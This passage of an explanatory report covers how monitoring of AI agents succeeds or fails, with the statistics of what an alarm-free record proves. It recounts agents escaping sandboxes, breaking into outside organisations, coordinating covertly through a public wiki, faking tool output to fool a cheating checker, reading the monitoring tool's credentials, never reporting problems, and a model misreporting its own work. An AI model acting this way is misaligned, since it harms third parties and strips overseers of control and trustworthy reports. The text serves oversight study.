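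It has also not published a false-alarm rate. The evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, of which 1,200 used the board, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 188 false alarms. At half an hour each, checking them would take 94 hours. The real rate may be much lower, but it is probably higher than for ordinary coding, because agents in a hacking test legitimately do many things that resemble an attack.

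A page would also not have stopped anything by itself. People received the port-sweep alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue. The claim also covers only the Hugging Face break-in. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents ran code in an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had put online. A page "more than a day" before the Hugging Face break-in could have come before or after the agents ran that code.

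Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit. But their findings are relevant to how far a monitor could have trusted the records. The agents believed that a program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fake their tools' output. They succeeded in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

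OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors read a different record. The damage was limited in any case, because the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and an agent had to take visible steps to set one up. The agents also made little effort to change their written reasoning, so a monitor that read only tool results would have been easier to mislead than one that also read the reasoning.

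In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. These problems do not refute OpenAI's claim, because recognising that an agent is attacking another company is easier than reconstructing the whole incident. But a monitor that accepts an agent's own account of its actions could rate an attack as less serious than it is.

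OpenAI also could not rely on the agents to report problems. A search of the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which one did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

### The 30-minute rule and other changes

OpenAI has since connected its reasoning monitors to a system that notifies security and research staff. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

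This reverses the default. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false to keep it running. The port sweep had happened, so on a strict reading the alert was not false and they would have had to pause the run. However, a responder could still decide that a port sweep is normal in a hacking test and call the alert a false alarm. Much therefore depends on how a severe alert is defined. OpenAI is still writing the rules for this and intends to include unauthorised coordination between agents.

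The alert of 19 July shows how much a time limit could matter. It fired at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Before then, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, took control of a server and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for sensors used by the monitoring tool that raised the alert, and these might have helped an agent interfere with the tool. With limits of half an hour for the notice and half an hour for the decision, the runs would have been paused by 13:03, about an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. However, the rule as OpenAI describes it covers alerts from the reasoning monitors, and this alert came from a security tool.

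OpenAI has also widened its monitoring coverage. It says reasoning monitors are now compulsory for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, they are compulsory whenever the models use tools. The new rules cover evaluations like ExploitGym, which earlier monitoring missed, but they leave out weaker models, which can also misuse tools.

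OpenAI is also changing its ordinary telemetry. It is setting up a common minimum of monitoring for accounts, networks and administrative actions across its research systems, and adding sensors on individual machines, tripwires, and automated probes that test the controls. It is also building a tool to stop every run of a given type at once. The need for this tool became clear during the clean-up. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but they then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A company needs a complete list of what is running, both to stop it and to calculate coverage.

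### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and gained access to three organisations' systems. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic found them in late July, so the first went unnoticed for about three months or more.

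Anthropic made the discovery by searching records it already had, not through an alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it searched them because of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, so the search took less than a week.

Reports differ on whether the victims had noticed anything. According to the Inquirer, neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had discovered the breaches before that week. State of AI puts the number of organisations that had not noticed at two.

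Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it reviewed 141,006 runs. If each of the three incidents occurred in a single run, about one run in 47,000 contained a breach. A monitor that read a random 1% of the runs would have had a 3% chance of including any of them. OpenAI's message board, which involved 1,200 agents, would have shown up in almost any sample, but catching isolated breaches like these requires a monitor that reads every run, or at least every run that could reach the internet.

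Outsiders played a larger part in another OpenAI case. Agents allowed to read the internet but not write to it found that they could edit DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, and used it as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) traces the activity to May and cites outside researchers who counted about 17,000 suspected agent edits across several sites. The wiki's administrator noticed the pages and began deleting them, but the agents kept posting. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. The edits were public from the start, so any reader of the wiki could see them without access to OpenAI's telemetry.

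## What a period without alarms establishes about safety

OpenAI lists no alert between 5 and 19 July 2026, although its agents broke into Hugging Face during those two weeks. The company has since reviewed its models' activity more widely. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these incidents may have set off alarms at the time, but probably not all of them did, because the review would then have had little to find.

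An absence of alarms is still some evidence of safety, and its strength can be calculated. Suppose the refund shop releases a new version of its agent. In the first 30 days the agent makes 288,000 runs and no alarm reaches the staff. The manager concludes that the new version is safe, by which she means that it has no defect that causes wrong refunds. She is relying on five premises:

1. The monitor received the events from the runs.
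2. A wrong refund would have changed those events.
3. The change would have pushed the anomaly score over the threshold.
4. The alarm would have reached someone.
5. The coming months will resemble the past one.

### The five premises

#### The events were recorded

People monitor the parts of a system where they expect trouble, so unexpected failures are likely to happen in the parts they left out. OpenAI wrote in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. It considered these its riskiest workloads, but the attack on Hugging Face came from evaluations.

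This premise is the easiest of the five to check, because the shop can compare its telemetry with the payment provider's records. A company can also monitor nearly everything instead of choosing what to monitor. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Some settings may still be unmonitored, but a company that knows which ones can list them.

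#### A failure would have changed the events

A model can fail without leaving any sign in its reasoning or its answers. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that intends to cheat but leaves this out. Monitorability can get worse from one version to the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and had not done.

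Some failures, though, show up in outside records whatever the model writes, as a double payment does on a bank statement. The premise is therefore strong for failures the shop can check against outside facts, but weak for those that depend on judgement. The manager could reasonably claim that the agent made no double payments in the month, but she has much less support for claiming that it made no wrong refunds.

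#### The change would have crossed the threshold

Operators often set thresholds by how many alarms their staff can read. When the shop did this in its bad month, its monitor caught only about 31% of failures. Monitors that work in stages lose further cases at each stage. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses small classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, tool actions and sequence of events. If there were three such stages before a human, and each passed on 90% of the real failures it received, only about 73% would reach a person.

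An operator can test this premise by replaying an old failure through the current monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI did so with the records of the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also replayed a small set of cases in which a model built for long tasks had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity.

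A live incident from September is better evidence than replays, which are run with hindsight. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes. But this is only one detection in one attempt, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%.

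#### The alarm would have reached someone

"No alarm" in the manager's monthly report may only mean that nobody passed one on, as apparently happened with OpenAI's port-sweep alert in June. The manager should therefore check the monitor's own alarm log rather than count the messages she received.

Operators can also set a run to stop when nobody responds to an alert. Under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. A broken pager then interrupts the work, and people notice that quickly. In the September incident, the alert also reached a person, who began reviewing it three minutes after the monitor raised it. But an automatic pause can only follow an alarm, so it gives no protection when the monitor misses the failure.

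#### The future resembles the monitored period

A record without alarms describes the agent, customers and tools of one period, and all of these change. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, note that an agent's behaviour can drift with its memory, with updates and with changes to the workflow around it. They sorted 262 papers on how to validate such systems and found that 105 deal mainly with behaviour and only 14 with temporal validity, which includes whether a result still holds later. The counts measure how much attention a subject gets, not the quality of the work, but they suggest that researchers have done little on whether past results still hold.

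A system that raised no alarms in testing can still fail in use, even within the same company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was released for limited internal use and then failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, added a monitor that reads whole sessions, and restored limited access.

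Everyone has to rely on past evidence, but the manager can attach conditions to her conclusion. She could record which model, tools, policies and product range the clean month covered, and start a new count when any of them changes. Mirto and colleagues likewise want operators to renew their evidence after deployment. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) treat even the thresholds for moving a project from pilot to full use as provisional, because only real operation can validate them. All of this evidence is weaker if the system adapts to being watched, for example by behaving well only when it detects a monitor or a test.

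### How far a clean month lowers the chance of a defect

Except for the premise about the future, the premises combine into a single number, the chance that a defect would have raised an alarm that someone saw. Suppose the shop estimates a 95% chance that the events of a defect's failures reach the monitor, an 80% chance that they then look different from healthy ones, an 85% chance that the difference crosses the threshold, and a 93% chance that the alarm reaches a person. Each estimate applies to the cases that passed the step before, so they multiply:

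`0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.60`

The shop therefore has a 60% chance of learning about a defect, even though no single step looks very weak.

Suppose also that the manager's experience with earlier releases suggests a 10% chance of a defect, and that a healthy month has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. In 1,000 such releases, the average result would be as follows:

| | Releases | Alarm during the month | Clean month |
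|---|---|---|---|
| With a defect | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Without a defect | 900 | 45 | 855 |

There are 895 clean months, and in 40 of them the agent has a defect. The chance of a defect after a clean month is therefore

`0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 4.5%`

The month without alarms lowered the chance of a defect from 10% to 4.5%. An alarm would have been more informative, raising the chance to 57%, because 60 of the 105 months with an alarm involve a defect.

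If the monitor was down all month, it raised no alarms whether or not the release had a defect. The chance of a defect therefore stays at 10%, even though the manager's screen looks the same as it would if a working monitor had found nothing.

Usually she can't be certain either way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitor was dead. A release with a defect then gives a clean month with probability 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.52, and one without a defect with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96. The result is

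`0.10 × 0.52 / (0.10 × 0.52 + 0.90 × 0.96) = 5.7%`

Doubt about the monitor does more damage when the monitor is good:

| Detection rate over the month | Monitor certainly worked | 20% chance that it was dead |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.3% |

With a 95% detection rate, doubt about whether the monitor was running makes a defect more than four times as likely. The shop would gain far more from making sure that the monitor was running than from improving the detection rate from 95% to 100%.

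The weight of the evidence doesn't depend on the initial 10% estimate, which may be only a guess. A clean month is 0.40/0.95 = 0.42 times as likely with a defect as without one, so it multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.42 whatever they were before. Someone who began with a 50% probability of a defect would end at 30%, and someone who began at 1% would end at 0.4%. They can agree on how much the month added and still disagree about whether to keep the release in use.

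Whether more clean months make a defect less likely depends on why the monitor misses defects. If a defect has an independent 60% chance of raising an alarm each month, the chance of a defect falls to 1.9% after two clean months and 0.8% after three. But a monitor often misses a defect for a reason that doesn't change, such as telemetry that omits the refund amount. If the monitor always detects 60% of possible defects in the first month and never detects the other 40%, the chance of a defect stays at about 4% no matter how many more clean months follow.

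### The rule of three

The manager may also want to know how often refunds could be going wrong without anyone having seen a case. Let p be the chance that a run fails, and assume that runs fail independently. The chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, she looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

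`e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n`

The rule of three estimates an upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs completed without a failure. For a month of 288,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 3/288,000, or 1 in 96,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one month in twenty would pass without a failure.

At a rate of 1 in 96,000, the shop would average three wrong refunds a month. So even if staff checked every refund in a month and found no mistakes, they couldn't rule out an average of nearly three a month. The limit also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being lower, because that conclusion would require a prior estimate, like the 10% above.

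#### Adding coverage and detection

The limit of 1 in 96,000 applies only if the shop would have seen every failure. If the monitor covers a share c of the runs and detects a share d of the failures in them, it in effect watches n × c × d runs. With 90% coverage and 50% detection, the limit for the covered runs is

`3 / (288,000 × 0.90 × 0.50) = 1 in 43,200`

This is still a tight limit, but it says nothing about the other 28,800 runs. If the manager assumes nothing about them, all of them could have failed, and the limit for the whole workflow becomes

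`0.90 × 1/43,200 + 0.10 × 1 = 10.002%`

Nearly all of this comes from the uncovered runs. Perfect detection in the covered part would reduce the figure only to 10.001%.

| Coverage | Detection | Limit for covered runs | Limit for all runs, with no assumption about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 980 |
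| 90% | 50% | 1 in 43,200 | 1 in 10 |
| any | 0% | none | none |

OpenAI reported 99.9% coverage of its internal coding traffic in March. The same coverage would leave 288 of the shop's runs unseen, which would weaken the overall limit by a factor of almost 50. With 50% detection, coverage would have to exceed 99.998% before the unseen runs added less uncertainty than the limited number of seen runs.

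It is reasonable to believe that some unseen runs succeeded, and a modest assumption about their failure rate lowers the limit greatly. If the manager accepts that unseen runs fail at most ten times as often as covered ones, the overall limit at 90% coverage is about 1 in 23,000. If she allows a factor of 100, it is about 1 in 4,000. The assumption needs support from outside the monitor, such as the phone desk's count of customer complaints about refunds. Without such support, the workflow looks safe because of the assumption rather than the record.

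#### When the monitor cannot see one type of failure

If the monitor never detects a type of failure, the calculation divides 3 by zero, so there is no upper limit on how often that failure occurs. It could happen in every run and the record would still be clean. For example, the refund agent might be refusing valid refunds because its policy service returns the wrong rules. A monitor that tracks error counts would raise no alarm, whether this happened once or 288,000 times.

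An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose the shop's 50% comes from a test with equal numbers of double payments and wrongly refused refunds, and the monitor caught all the double payments but none of the wrong refusals. The table would then give a limit of 1 in 48,000 with full coverage, but the actual limit would be 1 in 96,000 for double payments, and there would be no limit for wrong refusals. The shop should calculate a separate limit for each type of failure, using a detection rate from a test with known failures.

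#### Runs that fail together

The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent. If the policy service returns the wrong rules for a day, thousands of runs may fail for the same reason. For faults like this, the shop's sample is 30 days, not 288,000 runs. Even if none of those 30 days had such a fault, it could still occur on almost 10% of days.

The count also starts again when the agent changes. A shop that installs a new model every week has only 67,200 runs for each version, which gives a limit of 1 in 22,400 even with complete monitoring. The earlier versions are relevant only to the extent that the new one behaves like them.

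### What a finite record can settle

These limits all concern rates. Some claims about an agent do not, and whether a record can settle them depends on their logical form. Researchers in runtime verification distinguish safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. This sense of "safety" is narrower than the one in the manager's question.

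| Claim | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays the same refund twice | No, because a later run could do so | Yes, with one double payment |
| This request eventually gets an answer | Yes, once the answer arrives | No, because the answer could still come |
| This request gets an answer within ten minutes | Yes | Yes, once ten minutes have passed |
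| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |

Complete payment records can prove that the agent paid nobody twice in September, but no number of past records can prove that it never will. If some of September's records are missing, it may have to remain unknown whether the agent paid anyone twice even in that month.

A rule that the agent "eventually answers" every customer sets no deadline, so a customer who has waited three weeks could still get an answer without the rule being broken. A monitor for this rule can confirm that individual requests were answered, but it can never raise an alarm. The absence of alarms is therefore no evidence that the agent follows the rule, because there would be none even if it answered nobody.

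The shop could solve this problem by replacing "eventually" with a deadline, such as "within ten minutes". Its monitor could then give a definite verdict on every request. Choosing the deadline involves the same trade-off as choosing any other threshold.

Operators can similarly replace other vague aims with rules that an event could refute. For example, no event would refute "The agent treats customers fairly", so they could replace it with "The agent refuses no refund that the written policy allows". Refusing an allowed refund would refute the new rule, although someone has to compare the refusal with the policy. The rule covers only part of what people mean by fairness, so a clean record under it supports only that part.

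### Why observation cannot show very low failure rates

The lower the failure rate an organisation needs to establish, the longer it has to watch. If one wrong refund in a million is acceptable, the shop needs three million runs without an alarm, or 313 days, provided its monitoring detects every failure. At a detection rate of 50%, it needs six million runs, or 625 days. Establishing a rate of one in a billion would take 856 years, even if the monitoring detected every failure.

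In aviation, a common target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would have to observe three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years with one aircraft. With 10,000 aircraft flying continuously, it would take about 34 years, and any software correction during that time would change the system they were testing.

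Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, describe this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also explain why it remains when separate teams write several versions of a program and the system compares their results. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Engineers could then test each version in a realistic time and multiply the failure probabilities. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the failures may not be independent. To show that they are, the engineers would have to observe the versions together for as long as they would have had to test a single system.

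Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone should believe after watching a system work without failure for a time t, if that is the only information available. Assuming a constant failure rate, the chance that it will work for a further time s is

`t / (t + s)`

After 30 clean days, the shop's agent has a 50% chance of another 30. Its chance of staying clean for a year is 8%, and the chance is above 95% only for the next 38 hours. An agent would have to run for a billion hours without failure before it had even a 50% chance of running for another billion without one.

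The condition "if that is the only information available" matters because people usually know more about a system than its past record. Littlewood and Strigini examined other sources of confidence, including good development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proofs. They accepted that these help but did not think they could justify such extreme figures.

For most of the shop's failures, a rate of one in a million would be more than acceptable. For the most expensive ones, the shop can change the design instead of monitoring for longer. If the payment service rejects any second payment with the same order number, an engineer can read and test the few lines of code that do this. She might miss a mistake, but checking a short, fixed rule is feasible, unlike observing a billion refunds.

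### Monitoring in safety cases

Where failures could do great harm, engineers therefore combine records with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases, and AI companies are now trying to write them for their most capable models.

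*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments that can be used in a safety case: that the model cannot do serious harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment).

A period without alarms supports an alignment argument, as the Bayesian calculation describes, because a model that often attempted harm would probably have set some off. It gives much less support to a control argument, because if the model attempted no harm, the record doesn't show whether the safeguards would have stopped an attempt. A control argument therefore needs tests with deliberate attempts at harm, and a company that cites the same quiet year for both arguments overstates its evidence for control.

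#### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody fully predicted.

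Two news reports give the details on monitoring. One is The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The other is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Most of the measures strengthen one of the manager's five premises:

| Premise | Measure in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The events were recorded | Keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards |
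| A failure would have changed them | Hide the model's reasoning from the programs that grade it, so that training does not teach it to evade a monitor |
| The change would have crossed the threshold | Use a monitor with high recall, meaning a high detection rate, for known types of misbehaviour |
| The alarm would have reached someone | Page a person on call, and pause the run if nobody acknowledges the alert in time |
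| The future resembles the monitored period | Track whether models recognise tests, and have a plan for pausing all affected runs when a new finding undermines the case |

To keep a team from judging its own work too kindly, the guidelines also require a second team member to write a dissent that identifies gaps in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims.

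Dissent is especially useful for questioning premises that the record can't test. In the shop's case, a colleague might ask the manager how she knows the monitor was running, which would raise her estimate from 4.5% to 5.7%. Or the colleague might point out that the phone desk's copy of the agent sends no telemetry.

Requiring high recall for known types of misbehaviour is weaker than it may seem, because it limits missed cases only for the types on the list. The refund monitor, for example, detects double payments but not wrong refusals. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. Outside reaction has been cautiously favourable. thezvi doesn't know whether the measures would be enough, but thinks they would be far ahead of present practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

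By November OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage. It relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxes, monitoring and training meant to make the model behave well, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. During training, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's behaviour, it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring.

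Such layers can achieve a failure rate too low for observation alone to show, but only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli found the same condition for programs with several versions. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in 100 and fail independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But if a single cause disables all three for one action in 1,000, the failure rate is at least one in 1,000. The July attacks came close to such a case, because the agents that escaped their sandbox also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool.

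New findings can also undermine a safety case when no alarm has gone off. OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, as Singh reports, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A monitor records what models do, so it would not have flagged a weakness that no model had used yet.

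### What companies have promised about unnoticed failures

In a 2025 review, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria they adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion is whether a company justifies its belief that thresholds "will not be crossed unnoticed".

A threshold here is a minimum level of protection rather than an anomaly score. For example, a company might require that users get past its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts. To meet the criterion in full, the company has to describe how it continuously monitors the safeguards' effectiveness, justify suitable confidence that it would detect protection falling below the threshold, and analyse how the monitoring could fail. The shop's manager would need much the same support for her premises about the threshold and the alarm.

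| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| 25% | Cohere, G42, Naver, Nvidia |
| 10% | Microsoft |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, xAI |

The companies with 50% had at least connected monitoring to their safeguards. Google DeepMind said it may update its safety cases after monitoring a released model, but did not commit to regular stress tests. Anthropic's policy at the time went further in one respect by requiring the company to specify in advance, for models above a certain level of capability, what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range. Specifying the evidence in advance is good practice for any operator, because once a month has passed without alarms, it is easy to accept that as proof of safety.

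Outside checks were even rarer. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on a separate criterion for whether third parties repeat the tests of a company's safeguards.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company may monitor its safeguards better or worse than its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and companies have had time to revise their policies since. The low scores are still plausible, because no company in the review scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards against misuse. Without a numerical threshold, such as the 1% in the example, a company cannot calculate how likely its monitoring is to miss a crossing.

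## How to find out whether a monitor works

The shop's manager multiplied four estimates to get a 60% chance that her monitor would reveal a defect. She can measure these quantities instead, but she will need several methods because no single method finds all the failures that a monitor can miss.

### Breaking something on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to test whether the alarm goes off and reaches a person. For example, an employee could place test orders whose refunds go to the shop's own account, and make the policy service return the wrong rules for those orders. She then checks whether the telemetry recorded the failure, whether the score crossed the threshold, and whether the person on call received and understood the alarm. If no alarm comes, these checks show her which step to repair.

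The share of injected faults that raise an alarm estimates the monitor's detection rate. If 12 of 20 faults raise an alarm, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36–81%. With 120 of 200, the interval narrows to 53–67%. Both intervals apply only to faults like the injected ones. For example, a test that injects the same double payment 200 times gives a precise detection rate for that fault but no information about how often the monitor catches wrong refusals.

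A fixed rule needs fewer tests, because a single violation shows whether it can fire. Wu, whose personal assistant had 22 silent failures, made such a test compulsory and calls it sabotage validation. Whoever adds a check must first break the thing it protects, see the check fire, and then undo the damage.

One new check still passed when sabotaged. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code under a particular name in a configuration file, but 67 checks had theirs under a different name. For those, the program ran an empty string, which can never fail, so all 67 had passed for months. Sabotage also exposed checks that searched the source code for a required line and found it in their own text, so they would have passed even if the line had been deleted from the program.

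The sabotage has to be realistic. In another case, the assistant sent three message windows instead of four, but twelve of Wu's tests passed because they used headings in a format the real program never produces. The shop could make the same mistake by hand-writing a trace without `check_policy` and feeding it to the rule. Removing the policy check from a test copy of the agent is better, because that also tests the code that emits and delivers the spans.

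Fault injection can test only the checks that exist. In Wu's review of 15 incidents, the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none and given a partial warning of two. Twelve were of a kind that no check had ever covered. The checks added afterwards would mostly or fully block 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring. Wu concludes that audits are "regression engines, not prediction engines", meaning that they stop old failures from returning but do not anticipate new ones. Failures that the checks caught at once never entered his collection, which makes it less surprising that the earlier checks fully caught none. The 87% is also the judgement of Wu and the AI model that helped him write the new checks. His general point is still plausible, and it applies to fault injection too, since staff can inject only failures they have thought of.

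Wu tried to overcome this limit with 16 destructive scenarios, ten based on known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16, but only after he added new checks in response to the blind-spot tests. The final score therefore shows that he closed those gaps, but it is not an estimate of how many unknown failures the checks would catch.

### Natural failures

Dubey's monitor, which adds up prediction errors over the steps of a run, detected many of the loops and changes of goal that he injected. He then collected 30 runs without injecting anything, at a high temperature so that the model would make more mistakes of its own. Eleven runs failed, seven because the agent stopped without finishing, three because it invented a count, and one because it gave an answer that its search results did not support.

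The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC on the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, depending on the version, so it tended to rate healthy runs as more suspicious than failed ones. A five-line check of whether the run had ended with an answer caught all seven unfinished runs without a false alarm.

These samples are tiny. One detection in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. With 11 failures and 19 healthy runs, a detector that guesses would get an AUROC of 0.42 or lower about a quarter of the time, and 0.31 or lower about 4% of the time. The 0.42 is compatible with guessing, and the 0.31 is weak evidence that the monitor did worse than guessing. In the 0.31 case, the monitor also still had its old baseline, which did not fit the higher temperature. The experiment cannot establish how well the monitor detects natural failures, but it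 gives no support for assuming that it detects them at the same rates as injected faults.

Dubey tried to get a larger sample. He committed to his analysis in advance and required at least ten invented results, but 55 runs produced only two, so he made no claim about detection. Across all 175 natural runs, two contained invented inputs. At that rate, ten examples would take about 875 runs. Provoking the model to invent things gave him 26 cases but left only two healthy runs, too few for the monitor's baseline.

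Injected faults can also make a monitor look worse than it is. When Dubey corrupted a tool result, its text stayed the same in some of the agent frameworks, so features computed from that text could not detect the fault. Anyone who injects a fault should confirm that it took effect before counting a miss.

### Why test sets age

Once the shop has 200 good test failures, it will want to use them for years. Ma and colleagues give three reasons why that does not work:

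- Tasks leak. Published problems end up in training data, and models that remember the answers no longer make the mistakes that the test needs.
- Recorded runs expire, because they contain the errors of the model that produced them.
- New runs need new labels, and reading long traces by hand is expensive.

MAADBench, an escape-room benchmark, can generate new material on demand. A program links small tasks so that the result of one is the input to another, which allows about 10³⁷ combinations. Agents built on the model of interest then play the game. Because every task has a known answer, an operator can produce new runs and label them after changing models, without needing people to read the runs.

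The September data show why this matters. Five models played the same 200 rooms, and their mistakes differed greatly. The table gives the share of correct steps for three of the models:

| Model | Choosing the next puzzle | Reading a clue among distractions | Using a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 100% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 98% | 67% |

A test set made from DeepSeek-R1's runs would contain no wrong puzzle choices, although GPT-5.4 gets about a third of these choices wrong. Detector performance also depended on which model produced the runs, and the AUROC of one LLM judge varied by almost 0.38 for this reason.

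New rooms contain new puzzles but the same seven kinds of step, so they won't produce an entirely new type of failure. Some of the maths and coding tasks come from public benchmarks, so models may already know parts of a room. A detector that does well on escape rooms may still do badly on refunds. The shop could still use the method by generating random orders and policies with known correct decisions and running the agent on them after every model change.

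OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) notes that test environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models look artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so a monitor's score on test runs may not apply to live runs.

### The best score that the record allows

A low score can mean that the monitor is poor or that the record lacks the necessary information. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates the two causes by calculating the best result that any monitor could achieve from one run. The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of healthy runs that raise no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The upper limit is

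`1/2 + 1/2 × TV`

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the possible records of failed runs differ from those of healthy runs. It is 0 if the two sets of records look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.2, no monitor can exceed 60%, however capable it is.

Xu tested nine language models on simulated data leaks with a known TV. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program scored 100% while the models averaged 60.9%, so the models failed to use information that was in the record.

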